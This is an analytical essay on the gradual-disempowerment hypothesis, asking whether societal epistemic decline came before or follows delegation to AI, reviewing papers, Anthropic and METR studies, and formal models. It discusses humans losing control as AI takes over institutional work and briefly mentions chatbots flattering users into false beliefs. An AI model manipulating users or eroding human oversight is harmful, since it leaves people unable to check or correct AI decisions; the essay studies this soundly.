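# Did epistemic decline come before large-scale delegation to AI, or does it follow from it?

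## The disagreement over timing and where it came from

Gradual disempowerment is the hypothesis that people could lose control of their economies, governments and cultures step by step, without machines suddenly seizing power, because AI systems take over the work and thinking that those institutions used to need from humans. Writers who take the hypothesis seriously disagree about when human knowledge and judgment decline. Some expect people to hand their decisions to AI first, then fall out of practice, and eventually lose the ability to tell whether the decisions are good. Others think societies had already become worse at finding things out and correcting their mistakes before AI could take over much, and that this earlier decline helps explain how quickly and completely people now hand decisions over.

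The delegation-first view is that epistemic decline results mainly from large-scale delegation to AI. The decline-first view is that the decline was already advanced before then and affects how fast and how deeply delegation proceeds. A legislator who accepts the delegation-first view can hope to protect human judgment by slowing delegation while that judgment is still sound. If the decline-first view is right, the legislature may already struggle to notice the problem, let alone enforce a limit. Both views could be partly right, since a society's judgment could be poor before delegation and get worse because of it. There may also have been no general decline.

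### Basic terms

Epistemic capacity is the ability of people and institutions to form accurate beliefs, check claims and correct mistakes. A town has it when a laboratory tests the tap water, the local newspaper prints the results, and the council replaces a pipe after a bad result, even if hardly anyone in the town understands the chemistry.

Epistemic decline is a lasting fall in that capacity across a society. It would mean, for example, that town after town lost its laboratory and newspaper, so contaminated water that would once have caused a scandal within weeks went unnoticed for years. This is much larger than the loss of a skill, such as a driver forgetting how to read a paper map.

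Delegation means letting an AI system make a judgment or decision that a person or institution would otherwise have made. A housing office delegates when a model ranks the applicants for a flat, which a caseworker used to do. Depth of delegation is how much an office hands over and how little it checks, and it does not always rise with the number of people who use AI. An office where forty caseworkers use a chatbot to tidy up their letters has delegated less than one where a single manager approves the model's ranking without reading it.

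The starting level is the epistemic capacity a society has when large-scale delegation begins. Most of the quarrel is about this quantity.

### Why institutions that need people tend to serve them

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes the argument that the later dispute refers to. It starts from the claim that economies and states serve people for two kinds of reason. People steer these systems on purpose, by voting and by choosing what to buy. The systems are also steered partly by their dependence on human labour and thought, without anyone intending it. A government that relies on its citizens' taxes has a reason to keep them healthy, educated and reasonably content. It also needs clerks and soldiers, who can refuse an order, leak a document or quit.

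AI weakens institutions' dependence on people. Once machines can do the work of clerks and soldiers, their refusal to work does the government little harm, and once machines generate most of the revenue, so does public discontent. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose deliberate control too, because votes and purchases carry less weight in systems that no longer need voters or customers. They point to rentier states, which live on income from oil or other resources and need little from their citizens, as a rough preview. Drift in one system also spreads to others, because wealth buys political influence, regulation reshapes markets, and culture affects what people demand of both. Eventually, humans can no longer command resources or influence outcomes, even though no one has plotted against them. Kulveit and colleagues also published the argument as a position paper at the 2025 International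 Conference on Machine Learning.

The decline-first objection is to the first of the paper's six core claims, that societal systems are at present "fairly aligned", meaning that they "broadly incentivize and produce outcomes that satisfy human preferences". A footnote clarifies that the paper does not claim these systems satisfy human preferences perfectly, or that they are just or ethical, only that they are aligned to some degree and that advances in AI threaten this alignment. The introduction acknowledges that societies have produced abhorrent outcomes in the past. Another of the six claims supposes that existing systems sometimes reward outcomes that are bad for people, in which case AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than humans did.

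So the argument can hold even if conditions were already fairly poor before large-scale delegation to AI. It requires that there is still something to lose and that human participation helps keep it in place. It does not obviously require a well-informed public, since the citizens of a rentier state may understand their situation perfectly well and still have little leverage.

### Sahoo's causal chain

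*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) focuses on human judgment. Policy myopia is the habit of attending to visible crises while neglecting slow structural dangers, and AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI able to do any intellectual work that a person can. Sahoo imagines a government that gets its information through AGI systems that amplify whatever holds attention. Outrages arrive quickly and seem to demand quick answers. A machine can supply those answers, which makes a committee of people weighing evidence look slow and expensive.

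Institutions therefore bypass the committee, and each time they do, its members lose practice and standing. An economist who can forecast systemic risks leaves because emergencies keep interrupting the work. Managers move analysts who might have prevented the next crisis onto the current one. In time nobody has the expertise or authority to challenge the AGI's decisions. Elections still take place and officials still sign budgets, but the important decisions happen elsewhere. Sahoo stresses that every step is a rational response to local incentives, which is why the process would be hard to stop. The paper also models this process with equations, including a threshold of capacity below which recovery becomes impractical.

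Sahoo's picture of the past matters to the question of timing. Sahoo writes that institutions have historically "aimed to maximize human welfare across populations and time horizons", but offers no argument for this, though a historian of almost any government would want one. In the closing pages, Sahoo asks what must follow if civilization "remains organized around human flourishing", which presupposes that it is organized that way now.

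The chain is also a loop. Sahoo writes that "reduced capacity enables deeper delegation", which then reduces capacity further. The decline-first view relies on that same link from reduced capacity to delegation, so the mechanism can support either view, depending on whether a reader starts the loop at delegation or at lost capacity. Some of the mechanism also doesn't require AI. Crises can drain money and staff from preventive work in any government whose attention follows the news, and in Sahoo's account AGI makes this much worse.

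### The objection to the starting condition

The decline-first view emerged in 2026 as a reply to these two papers. Its proponents can accept every step of Sahoo's chain and agree that AI will almost certainly speed up epistemic decline. The disagreement is over whether the decline begins after large-scale delegation or had already gone far enough to influence how delegation unfolds. According to the reply, both may be true.

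Kulveit and colleagues trace how the economy, culture and the state affect one another. Proponents of the decline-first view object that the quality of a society's thinking is a fourth factor that affects all three, and that leaving it out amounts to assuming it is healthy. "Fairly aligned" also has no defined threshold, so it is unclear what evidence would show that a society falls short of it. Public acquiescence is not enough to show that a society is fairly aligned, because people may put up with a system that serves them badly if they cannot see what is wrong with it or have no means of changing it.

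The more consequential claim is that a society whose epistemic capacity is already low will come to depend on AI faster and more deeply, and will find that dependence harder to reverse. Suppose the housing office had already cut its training budget and lost its experienced caseworkers before any vendor offered it a model. The remaining staff would have more reason to want the model, since they are overwhelmed, but they would be less able to spot a bad ranking and less likely to be able to take the job back. The case that this capacity is in fact low rests mainly on American evidence about schooling and literacy, the ownership and incentives of news media, and whose preferences government policy follows.

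This criticism is only partly fair to the 2025 paper, because alignment and epistemic capacity are different. A market can give people roughly what they want even if few of them understand it, and a government can ignore a well-informed population. Showing that institutions serve the public badly therefore does not show that the public or the institutions have become worse at knowing things. The objection applies more to Sahoo, whose causal argument depends on human capacity and whose account of the past is so generous.

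A holder of the decline-first view may argue that a society in epistemic decline would have trouble recognising it, so the lack of alarm is itself a symptom. Sahoo says something similar about disempowerment, which would go unnoticed because it was gradual. Either claim may be true. But if both alarm and its absence count as evidence of decline, neither side can settle the dispute by citing opinion about whether things are getting worse. Both need measures that do not depend on such opinion.

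*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) challenges a different premise, the assumption of uninterrupted AI progress, which its author finds in several gradual scenarios. A stall in progress would weaken the case that delegation leads to epistemic decline and leave open whether epistemic health was already low.

In a podcast interview with Robert Wiblin, David Duvenaud, a co-author of the 2025 paper, compared humanity's position to that of the English aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. The aristocrats owned the land and had the political connections, and Duvenaud says they "can see what's happening", yet they mostly took no part in an enormous new source of wealth. If the analogy holds, a high starting level offers little protection, because a group can understand a change in the economy and still lose its place. Wiblin's summary of the episode also notes that ordinary people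 had almost no control over their governments for most of history, and raises the possibility that democracy is a brief exception. This suggests that the 2025 argument rests on a fairly recent arrangement that lasts as long as states need their people, rather than on a long and healthy past.

Duvenaud's comparison does not rule out the decline-first view, though. The aristocrats could not have stopped industrialisation by understanding it better, but a modern legislature might still be able to restrict what officials hand to AI if it notices in time. How much the starting level matters depends on how much room there is for such choices.

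### An older version of the question

The same puzzle had come up several years earlier, in discussions of propaganda. *Persuasion Tools* (Kokotajlo, 2020), written when Daniel Kokotajlo was a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, considered what would happen if AI became good at changing minds well before it became generally intelligent. The post opened with remarks by other people. In one, Wei Dai imagined a system that could produce the most convincing arguments for any conclusion, tailored to any audience. In another, a commenter called Benquo asked, "What if most people already live in that world?" Such people would already have learned to distrust clever arguments and to go by whether the speaker seemed to be on their side. Benquo's question raised the possibility, before ChatGPT existed, that the decline came first.

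Kokotajlo's own forecast was that persuasion tools would improve slowly, defences would improve as well, and the net result would be "a deterioration of collective epistemology, but not a massive one". In this forecast, people's beliefs get worse because others have better tools to persuade them, whether or not those people have delegated any decisions to AI.

The starting level came up explicitly in the comments under Karnofsky (2021), *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, a post about forecasting when AI would transform the world. Holden Karnofsky was then co-chief executive of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. In January 2022 Kokotajlo listed persuasion tools among the ways AI might push humanity past a point of no return, by causing severe ideological strife or degrading public knowledge. Karnofsky was sceptical, partly because there was already plenty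 of strife and confusion. Kokotajlo replied that this supported his view, because existing strife was already making society handle problems such as COVID badly and AI would add to that strife.

In March 2022 Karnofsky proposed imagining a chart, starting at the dawn of civilization, of how easy it is to get the important parts of a society to recognise and deal with a tricky new problem. Karnofsky called this quantity "epistemic responsiveness" and guessed that it would vary chaotically, sometimes very high and sometimes very low, and that a given technology's effect on it would be hard to predict. It might be far below its peak today, in which case someone could say the point of no return had already passed. Radio, television and the internet had all changed how people come to believe things, and the reasoning that made AI persuasion look decisive would have implied several earlier points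 of no return.

In the comment, Karnofsky raised the possibility of a fall from a past peak in order to show how little anyone could infer about AI, not to support the decline-first view. Karnofsky's own impression was that people are quick to imagine decline and that 2021 looked like something of "an epistemic golden age", with unusually little censorship or conformism by historical standards and many good websites for anyone who wanted to understand the world.

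Kokotajlo agreed in April 2022 that responsiveness had risen and fallen over the centuries and had become extremely bad under totalitarian governments, which radio had helped to make possible. But Kokotajlo disputed that the next change was unpredictable, arguing that propaganda and censorship were getting cheaper and more effective and that nothing comparable was rising to counter them. Kokotajlo thought the golden age was real only for people who can resist their own side's propaganda, and observed that everyone believes they can. Information was more available than ever, but the best-informed people tended to be more polarized. Asked which changes had been most likely to disrupt public belief, Kokotajlo guessed that the internet and large-scale data ranked first and AI language models second, but was quite unsure of the order.

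Neither of them had a data series, but their exchange established that the choice of baseline can determine the answer. The early 2020s look good compared with the worst years of the twentieth century but may look poor compared with a more recent peak. A claim that decline "came first" therefore means little until someone has said when the decline began and from what level.

### A risk argument that leaves the starting level open

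In June 2026, a much larger group returned to the subject in *AI Epistemic Risks* (Yang, Casper and colleagues, 2026). Its thirty authors include the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the psychologists David Rand and Gordon Pennycook. They define epistemic risks as risks to humanity's collective capacity to form accurate beliefs, reason well and keep its information environment healthy. The capacity they describe is close to epistemic capacity as defined above.

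Yang and colleagues name three mechanisms by which AI could cause decline. The first is persuasion and manipulation, which covers deliberate political or commercial misuse and unintended harm, such as a chatbot flattering its user into a false belief. The second is cognitive offloading, in which people let a tool think for them and may lose the ability to do it themselves. The researchers hold that AI makes this possible in a qualitatively different way from earlier technologies. The third is feedback loops, between people and AI systems and among AI systems, that narrow the range of ideas both draw on. Yang and colleagues think these loops are already making ideas more uniform, and that the three mechanisms probably strengthen one another.

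Only offloading closely resembles the story in which delegation comes first and epistemic decline follows. Persuasion, as in Kokotajlo's forecast, can damage a society's beliefs without anyone delegating a decision. Evidence that AI harms human knowledge therefore doesn't necessarily show that delegation harms it.

The thirty authors also do not treat decline as inevitable. They write that AI could be "an unprecedented lever for improving epistemics", though they do not expect this to happen by default, and they propose changes to how AI systems are designed and used and to institutions and incentives. They take no explicit side on timing, but they assume that humanity still has a useful amount of epistemic capacity, since they advise acting before it "is eroded". They also argue that a society's ability to cope with AI may depend on how resilient its institutions are. Someone who holds the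 decline-first view would largely agree, but would doubt that those institutions are still resilient.

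## The separate claims in the dispute and what would count against each

Two people who disagree about whether epistemic decline came first may be disagreeing about any of four claims:

1. Epistemic capacity was falling before large-scale delegation began.
2. Lower capacity causes more delegation, or deeper delegation.
3. Delegation lowers capacity.
4. The starting level changes where a society ends up, and not only how soon it gets there.

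The decline-first view needs both claim 1 and claim 2. Suppose reading scores had been falling for ten years when chatbots arrived, but good and poor readers took up chatbots at the same rate and checked the answers equally well. Claim 1 would be true and claim 2 false, because the decline would have come first but had no effect on delegation. Falling test scores alone, however steep the fall, therefore cannot establish the decline-first view.

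The delegation-first view holds that delegation is the main cause of decline, so it requires claim 3 to be true and the effect to be large. It is compatible with claim 1. For example, in a city whose newspapers closed in 2010, engineers can still lose their judgment in 2027 by delegating to a model, and the later loss may be much larger.

Claims 2 and 3 are the two halves of the loop that Sahoo describes. In Sahoo's equations, delegation reduces capacity at a baseline rate of 8% a year, and the long-run result depends on initial capacity, which is claim 4. The equations don't settle claim 1, because a modeller can start them at any level of capacity.

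Claim 1 requires epistemic capacity to have declined, while claim 2 only requires it to be low. If a country's capacity had been poor for a century without declining, under claim 2 we would still expect it to delegate deeply. That might be just as worrying as a decline.

Evidence for one claim can easily be mistaken for evidence for another, as Sahoo's historical test shows. Sahoo sorted US federal spending into prevention and crisis response and found that prevention spending fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024, in constant dollars, and did not recover when the economy did. Sahoo presents this as support for the paper's account of how institutions lose capacity under AGI, but nearly all of that period passed before any agency could have delegated much to AI. Spending is only an input to capacity, so the figures may not show a loss of capacity. If they do, they support claim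 1 but do not test claim 3.

### What each claim predicts

Smartphones, the pandemic, school policy and an ageing population could each produce some of the same patterns even if delegation and capacity did not affect each other.

| Claim | What it predicts | What would count against it | What a third cause would produce instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Capacity was falling before large-scale delegation | Several measures, of people and of institutions, turn down before the start date and stay down | Measures hold steady or rise until the start date, or only one skill falls | A real fall with a telltale shape: a sudden drop in 2020 (pandemic), a fall in one country's schools (policy), a lower average with every age group steady (ageing), a slow slide in many countries as phones spread |
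| 2. Lower capacity causes more or deeper delegation | People and offices that scored lower before they had AI later hand over more and check less, given the same access and workload | Starting scores do not predict delegation, or stronger people and offices delegate more and check no better | Low scores and heavy delegation in the same places, because phone habits or disrupted schooling led to both; the link disappears among people with the same history |
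| 3. Delegation lowers capacity | Unaided performance falls more among those who delegate than among similar people who do not, chiefly on the tasks they hand over | Both groups change equally, or those who delegate improve | Performance falls among users and non-users alike, including on tasks nobody gives to AI |
| 4. The starting level changes the long-run outcome | Societies with the same AI but different starting levels settle at different levels and stay there | They reach the same level at different dates | Societies stay apart because their school policies or age structures still differ, whatever level they started from |

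A third cause would seriously threaten claims 2 and 3, which are about causes, but not claim 1, which is only about whether capacity fell. An uneven loss can sometimes help to separate possible causes. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) documents that students retain less mathematics with generative AI, a loss that calculators, spreadsheets and search engines had not produced. The losses were selective and depended on supervision and age. A phone habit that made students worse at everything would be unlikely to produce such an uneven pattern.

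Nobody can yet observe the outcome that claim 4 describes, because no society has delegated to AI on a large scale and then reached a stable state. For now, the case for the claim relies on formal models and analogies with older technologies.

### Choosing a measure of capacity

Tests of reading and arithmetic have the longest history, and testers can ask people the same questions decades apart. This makes them the best source for a pre-trend, the direction in which a measure was already moving before AI use became common. But they measure only individual skills, not whether a town has institutions such as a water laboratory, which its residents need however well they read.

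Surveys of factual knowledge are cheap to run, but a fall in scores is hard to interpret. People tend not to memorise what they expect to find again with a search engine, a habit that Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt (2026) discuss as the "Google effect" in *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction*. Someone who has forgotten the finance minister's name but can find it in ten seconds, and can recognise an unreliable website, has lost very little.

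The ability to spot errors comes closest to what epistemic capacity means. A researcher can plant mistakes in a report and count how many a reader catches. To test an institution such as a housing office, a researcher can give it a batch of files in which some of the rankings are plainly wrong, then measure how many it corrects and how long it takes. Such tests are seldom repeated in the same form over decades, so they are better for tracking the next ten years than for reconstructing the last twenty.

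Sahoo's proposed indicators for institutions are of mixed use here. One is how often officials challenge AI recommendations. This cannot reveal a decline that came before there were any recommendations to challenge, and it would also fall if the recommendations got better. Another is the ratio of human to machine decision time, which grows whenever the machine gets faster, even if the humans are as quick and careful as ever. The median tenure of experts in prevention work is more promising, since personnel records go back well before AI.

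Trust is a poor stand-in for any of these, because it can move either way when capacity falls. Suppose a council hides a bad water test and a reporter exposes it. Trust in the council drops because the town's means of catching errors worked. If the reporter's newspaper had closed the year before, trust would have stayed high. Sahoo describes a similar problem, the "legitimacy paradox", in which an AI system that allocates resources may look objective and so win the most trust in fields too complicated for people to check its decisions. A long fall in trust could therefore reflect worse institutions, a more observant public, or both.

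### Choosing a measure of delegation

Adoption, the number of people or firms using AI, is the easiest measure to collect but shows the least about the depth of delegation. The share of tasks handed over is a better measure, but it depends on whose tasks are counted. In Anthropic's Economic Index report of September 2025, 77% of business uses through the company's programming interface followed automated patterns, compared with about 50% of uses in its Claude chatbot. Benzinga's *Anthropic's Claude Study Reveals Surprising Shift in How Humans Work With AI* (2026) describes a later study of roughly 250,000 conversations, more than half of which involved handing over consequential work. None of these figures shows how carefully anyone checked the results.

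Even direct measures of oversight can conflict. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people supervise Claude Code, a programming agent (an AI system that can take actions such as running code). New users let it act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. By that measure, delegation increases with experience. Yet experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic attributes this to a change in method, from approving everything in advance to watching and stepping in.

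Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a study of about 400,000 sessions, found that the more a person knew about the subject, the more work Claude did per instruction. An expert can safely hand over more work if the expert will notice when the result is wrong, so the amount handed over is not enough on its own to show that claim 2 has the relationship backwards.

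The most informative measure of depth is therefore how often people accept wrong answers. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) summarises three preregistered experiments by Shaw and Nave, in which 1,372 participants could consult an AI assistant while solving puzzles that often prompt a quick wrong answer. The experimenters varied whether the assistant was right. Good advice raised accuracy, and faulty advice lowered it below that of people without an assistant. Shaw and Nave call the uncritical adoption of an AI's answer "cognitive surrender".

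The group without an assistant is essential because people who are weak at puzzles get many of them wrong unaided. A simple count of wrong answers therefore would not separate poor reasoning from deference to the machine. The measure of deference is the number of extra mistakes that faulty advice causes.

If a researcher testing claim 2 measures capacity by how well people spot errors, and delegation by how often they accept an AI's errors, the two measures will correlate almost by definition. To avoid this, the researcher should test capacity first, without AI and on different material, and observe delegation afterwards.

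Puzzle experiments also measure only whether people accept an AI's answer at the time. Guingrich and colleagues distinguish a person who asks an AI to gather the arguments and then decides from one who believes something mainly because the AI endorsed it. The second is much deeper delegation. When fully developed, it involves a belief that persists and guides what the person does months later, which a single laboratory session cannot detect.

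### When large-scale delegation began

Claim 1 depends on a start date, and there are at least four candidates.

The usual start date for large-scale delegation to AI is November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. The date is definite, and it leaves all of the 2010s in which to look for earlier decline. But it marks the start of mass adoption rather than delegation. Many early users wanted help with a letter or a poem, and very few institutions had let a chatbot make a decision.

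The spread of agents in 2025 and 2026 fits the definition of delegation better, since agents choose and carry out actions. But their use was concentrated in a few occupations. Software engineering accounted for almost half of the nearly a million agent actions that Anthropic analysed in early 2026, and the company described the period as the "early days of agent adoption".

Governments may not yet have delegated to AI on a large scale. Sahoo's scenario is set around 2049. If that date is right, any decline in public administration so far came before large-scale delegation, so claim 1 is easy to satisfy and what claim 3 describes has hardly had a chance to happen.

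Delegation can also be dated earlier. Sahoo (2026), in *Memetic Capture*, argues that recommendation algorithms already determine which ideas reach which people. Editors used to choose what the public read, so if handing that judgment to an algorithm counts as delegation, it was under way years before ChatGPT. A defender of the delegation-first view could then attribute much of the supposed earlier decline to delegation. This is legitimate only if they use the same definition throughout. Someone who counts social media feeds as delegation when explaining the 2010s cannot measure what came before delegation as if it began with ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

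Delegation is best dated separately for each kind of work, and the records occasionally allow some precision. In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research Claude performs, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The index uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Claude "leads" a task when it can do most of the work from a general instruction while people supervise. Claude led under 1% of the work in February 2026 and about 26% in August, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on the release. KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models*, a Reuters story, puts the share at 1% in March, so nearly all of the change took place within five months. No part of the measured work was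 fully autonomous.

The result still depends on what one counts. The Decoder reported that Claude writes over 90% of Anthropic's code, far more than the share of research it leads. The index also relies on Claude to investigate how about 15,000 sampled tasks were done, and on a separate copy of Claude to grade them. IT之家 reports that automated monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week for a closer look, and about 50 of those reach a human reviewer.

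Because the date is so precise, a researcher could compare the staff's unaided judgment before and after it, if anyone had tested that judgment beforehand. The case is also a problem for the simplest version of claim 2. Some of the fastest delegation on record happened among highly skilled AI researchers, presumably because the tool was good and the competition intense. Low capacity may still deepen delegation elsewhere, but delegation doesn't require it.

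### A decline that hides itself

The idea that a lack of alarm is itself a symptom of decline is reasonable as a warning, but it cannot count as evidence.

Public silence is evidence of decline only if silence is more likely in a declining society than in a healthy one. A healthy society has no decline to be alarmed about, so we would expect it to be silent. If decline is completely hidden from the people living through it, a declining society will be silent too, and silence can't distinguish the two. If decline is only partly hidden, a declining society will voice more alarm than a healthy one, and silence is mild evidence of health. Silence could still be a bad sign if healthy societies worry constantly as a matter of good habit, but that is a further claim that would need its own evidence.

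*Memetic Capture* contains the most developed version of the idea. Sahoo argues that cultural disempowerment is "self-concealing" because culture forms the preferences by which people judge their culture. If AI gradually changes what people want, they may never feel that they have lost anything. The argument is strong for values but carries over badly to knowledge. There may be no neutral standpoint from which to judge whether a society has come to want the wrong things, but there is a fact about whether a town's water contains lead. A chemist from elsewhere could test the water, or a frozen sample of it, and show that the town was mistaken even if everyone in it was content.

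Sahoo's proposed Cultural Human Influence Index would also detect a change that nobody had noticed. It is a weighted average of four scores: how much popular culture humans make, how much of its selection they control, how much they interact with one another instead of with AI, and how diverse AI-made culture is compared with human-made culture. A sharp enough fall in any score within a year would trigger a review. But three of the four scores measure how much people have handed over to AI, so the index mostly measures delegation, and using it to measure capacity would make claim 3 true by definition.

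The experiments give some support to the underlying worry. In Shaw and Nave's studies, consulting the assistant made people more confident, even when it had led them to a wrong answer. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that AI advice makes people less willing to admit ignorance, even when the advice is wrong and they have an incentive to be accurate. *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (2026) applies the confidence result to programming and argues that a team can lose its grasp of its own software while feeling that it understands it well. People's own reports are therefore a poor way to find out whether their judgment has suffered.

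Surveys about AI use are unreliable even among specialists. The AI evaluation organisation METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic risk report that relied partly on a survey about the use of Anthropic's models. METR judged the results to be weak evidence, citing the small sample, the wording of the questions and earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

Outside measures avoid the problem because they don't rely on the judgment of the people being studied. A later decline can't have changed the answer key to a test written in 1995. An examiner who plants ten errors in a file knows there are ten, no matter how vigilant the staff think they are.

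Outsiders still need access to internal records. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators examined internal evidence and freely published their main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Much of that evidence was also open to several interpretations. An agency or company that controls its own records can limit what the public learns about its judgment, even when the outside evaluator is competent and independent.

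## When the starting level of knowledge changes the outcome in formal models

So far, Claim 4, that the starting level of knowledge changes where a society ends up and not only how soon it gets there, rests mainly on formal models. In most of the models that can test the claim, the starting level determines the outcome only in a middle range of conditions. Outside that range, even a poorly informed society recovers if AI is weak or people keep up the effort of learning, and even a well-informed one declines if AI is accurate or cheap enough.

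### Sahoo's equations

In the appendix to Sahoo's paper, C is an institution's capacity to contest and change what an AGI recommends. D is delegation, the share of decisions about resources that no human deliberates on. Capacity changes from year to year as follows:

C(t+1) = C(t) × (1 − δD(t) − α)

Sahoo sets δ, the rate at which delegation erodes capacity, at 0.08 and α, the loss from disuse, at 0.09. The loss from disuse applies only in years when the capacity goes unused. D rises as C falls, and also when AGI systems amplify whatever is grabbing attention.

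Sahoo writes that this system has two stable outcomes. An institution with high initial capacity can contest the AGI's decisions and keep delegation low. If initial capacity is low, delegation rises towards 100% and capacity falls towards zero. So although Sahoo's account of history is generous, the model does not require institutions to start with high capacity.

The equation does not produce the two outcomes. It has no term for recovery through training, hiring or practice, so C can never rise. C holds steady only in a year when the institution delegates nothing and keeps its capacity in use. Any constant amount of delegation, however small, eventually takes C below any threshold, regardless of where C starts.

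If an institution delegates half its decisions and lets its capacity go unused, delegation removes 4% of capacity a year and disuse another 9%, so C shrinks by 13% a year. Sahoo gives no figure for the threshold below which recovery becomes infeasible. With an illustrative threshold of 0.1, an institution that starts at 1.0 reaches it in about 16.5 years and one that starts at 0.7 in about 14. Starting 30% lower therefore brings the crossing forward by about two and a half years, but both institutions end up below the threshold.

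The starting level would matter more if strong institutions delegated almost nothing. At 1% delegation, capacity that is in use takes nearly 2,900 years to fall from 1.0 to 0.1, which is in practice a second outcome. But that result depends on exactly how delegation responds to capacity, and Sahoo specifies only the direction.

The missing term also weakens two other findings. Sahoo varied δ from 0.03 to 0.15 and α from 0.02 to 0.15. The date of irreversibility moved between 8 and 50 years, while the endpoint stayed the same. Sahoo takes this as a sign of robustness, but the endpoint could hardly have changed when capacity can only fall. Sahoo also reports that a full package of safeguards puts capacity on a path to recovery, which the printed equation does not allow.

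The two rates are poorly supported. For the claim that complex skills fade by 10–20% a month without practice, Sahoo cites Lewandowsky, Oberauer and Brown (2009), *No temporal decay in verbal short-term memory*. A figure for what organisations lose when people in key roles change comes from Leggett (2021), *Feeding the beast: Superintelligence, corporate capitalism and the end of humanity*. Sahoo also converts monthly skill losses of 5–20% into an annual rate of 8–12%, yet notes that 10–20% a month would compound to 60–95% a year. The true rates may be close to 8% and 9%, but nobody has measured them. Sahoo acknowledges substantial uncertainty and suggests fitting the model to at least thirty years of data from several institutions.

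### A toy model with recovery

A small change to the equation shows what it takes for the starting level to matter. The numbers in this toy model are invented for illustration and come from no data:

C(t+1) = C(t) + 0.05 × (1 − C(t)) − 0.15 × D × C(t)

Each year, training and hiring restore 5% of the gap between an institution's capacity and the maximum of 1, while delegation removes up to 15% of the institution's current capacity. Institutions with a capacity of at least 0.5 delegate 20% of their decisions (D = 0.2), and weaker ones delegate 90% (D = 0.9).

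The tipping point is a starting knowledge level of 0.5. An institution that starts at 0.7 drifts down to 0.625 and stays there, because yearly gains and losses of knowledge balance at that level. One that starts at 0.45 falls to 0.27. Institutions that start at 0.51 and 0.49 would be hard to tell apart in the first year, but they end up as far apart as the first two.

If AI improves so that even strong institutions delegate 40% of their decisions, their gains and losses of knowledge balance at about 0.45, below the tipping point of 0.5. They fall past the tipping point, begin to delegate 90%, and end at 0.27 like the other institutions. An institution that starts at 1.0 reaches the tipping point after 22 years and one that starts at 0.7 after 15, so the starting level affects only the timing. In this model, the starting level stops affecting the final level once strong institutions delegate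 more than a third of their decisions.

The tipping point exists only because delegation jumps at 0.5. If delegation instead falls in a straight line, from 90% at zero capacity to 20% at full capacity, capacity ends at one third wherever it starts. Lower capacity still deepens delegation and delegation still lowers capacity, so claims 2 and 3 are true and Sahoo's loop still operates, but claim 4 is false. The starting level matters permanently only if delegation responds sharply to a loss of capacity at some point. A housing office would have a tipping point if it coped until its last experienced caseworker left and then handed over everything, but not if it handed over a few more files each time a caseworker left.

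### How effort sustains shared knowledge

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) derives a tipping point from people's incentives. Its model distinguishes general knowledge, which is useful to a whole community, from context-specific knowledge, which concerns one person's situation. A doctor, for example, needs to know both how a disease works and what is happening in a particular patient. The two kinds of knowledge are complements. In the model, context-specific knowledge is useless without general knowledge, though general knowledge may be of some use by itself.

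When the doctor works through a difficult case, the effort produces both kinds of knowledge. Most of the doctor's reward comes from treating the patient well. The small addition to medical knowledge helps all later doctors but is worth almost nothing to the doctor who made it, so doctors ignore it when deciding how hard to work. Economists call such a side effect an externality, and in this model it is the only source of new general knowledge.

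AI gives accurate advice about the individual patient and, in the basic version of the model, adds nothing to general knowledge. Doctors who have good advice gain less from studying the case themselves, so they put in less effort. Each may treat today's patient better with the advice, but together they pass on less knowledge to the next cohort.

Acemoglu and colleagues write X for the stock of general knowledge, measured by how precisely the community can estimate a truth that keeps shifting. The stock that one cohort inherits determines the stock that it leaves to the next:

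X(t+1) = 1 / [Σ² + 1 / (X(t) + λ × I × e)]

When I people each put in effort e and pool what they learn, they add λ × I × e to the stock of shared knowledge, X, where λ is the amount of shared knowledge produced by a unit of effort. The world then changes at a rate given by Σ², and some of this knowledge goes out of date. People put in more effort when X is higher, because studying a case is more useful when more is known about medicine, and less effort when AI is more accurate.

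This equation is the model's transition map. Applying it repeatedly, with each result as the next starting point, traces a society through time. A level of general knowledge that the equation leaves unchanged is a steady state. Zero is always a steady state, because without general knowledge nobody gains anything by studying a case.

Whether a society with very little general knowledge eventually loses it all depends on the elasticity of effort, the percentage by which effort changes when its reward changes by 1%. The threshold is an elasticity of 4. When general knowledge is very scarce, halving it cuts the effort needed to maintain it to a quarter and reduces the reward for effort by about 30%. At an elasticity of 4, that drop in reward also cuts effort to a quarter, which is just enough to maintain the remaining knowledge. If people respond less strongly to the reward, they make more than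 enough effort and knowledge grows, but if they respond more strongly, their effort falls short and knowledge declines to zero.

Under Proposition 3, when the elasticity is below 4, any society that starts with knowledge above zero converges on the same high level, so the starting level makes no lasting difference. More accurate AI lowers the level that societies converge on, so delegation does lasting harm. A world like this would fit the delegation-first view well.

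Above 4, the outcome depends on how accurate the AI is (Proposition 5). Below a threshold of accuracy, knowledge has three steady states: zero, a high level, and an unstable level between them that acts as a tipping point. Societies that start above the tipping point reach the high level, and those that start below it go to zero. As accuracy approaches the threshold, the tipping point and the high level move towards each other, and at the threshold they merge and disappear. Beyond it, knowledge collapses wherever a society starts. The fall is sudden, because a society can hold a substantial stock of knowledge just below the threshold but has no stable level above zero just past it.

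Claim 4 is therefore true in this model only if effort is highly elastic and AI is not too accurate.

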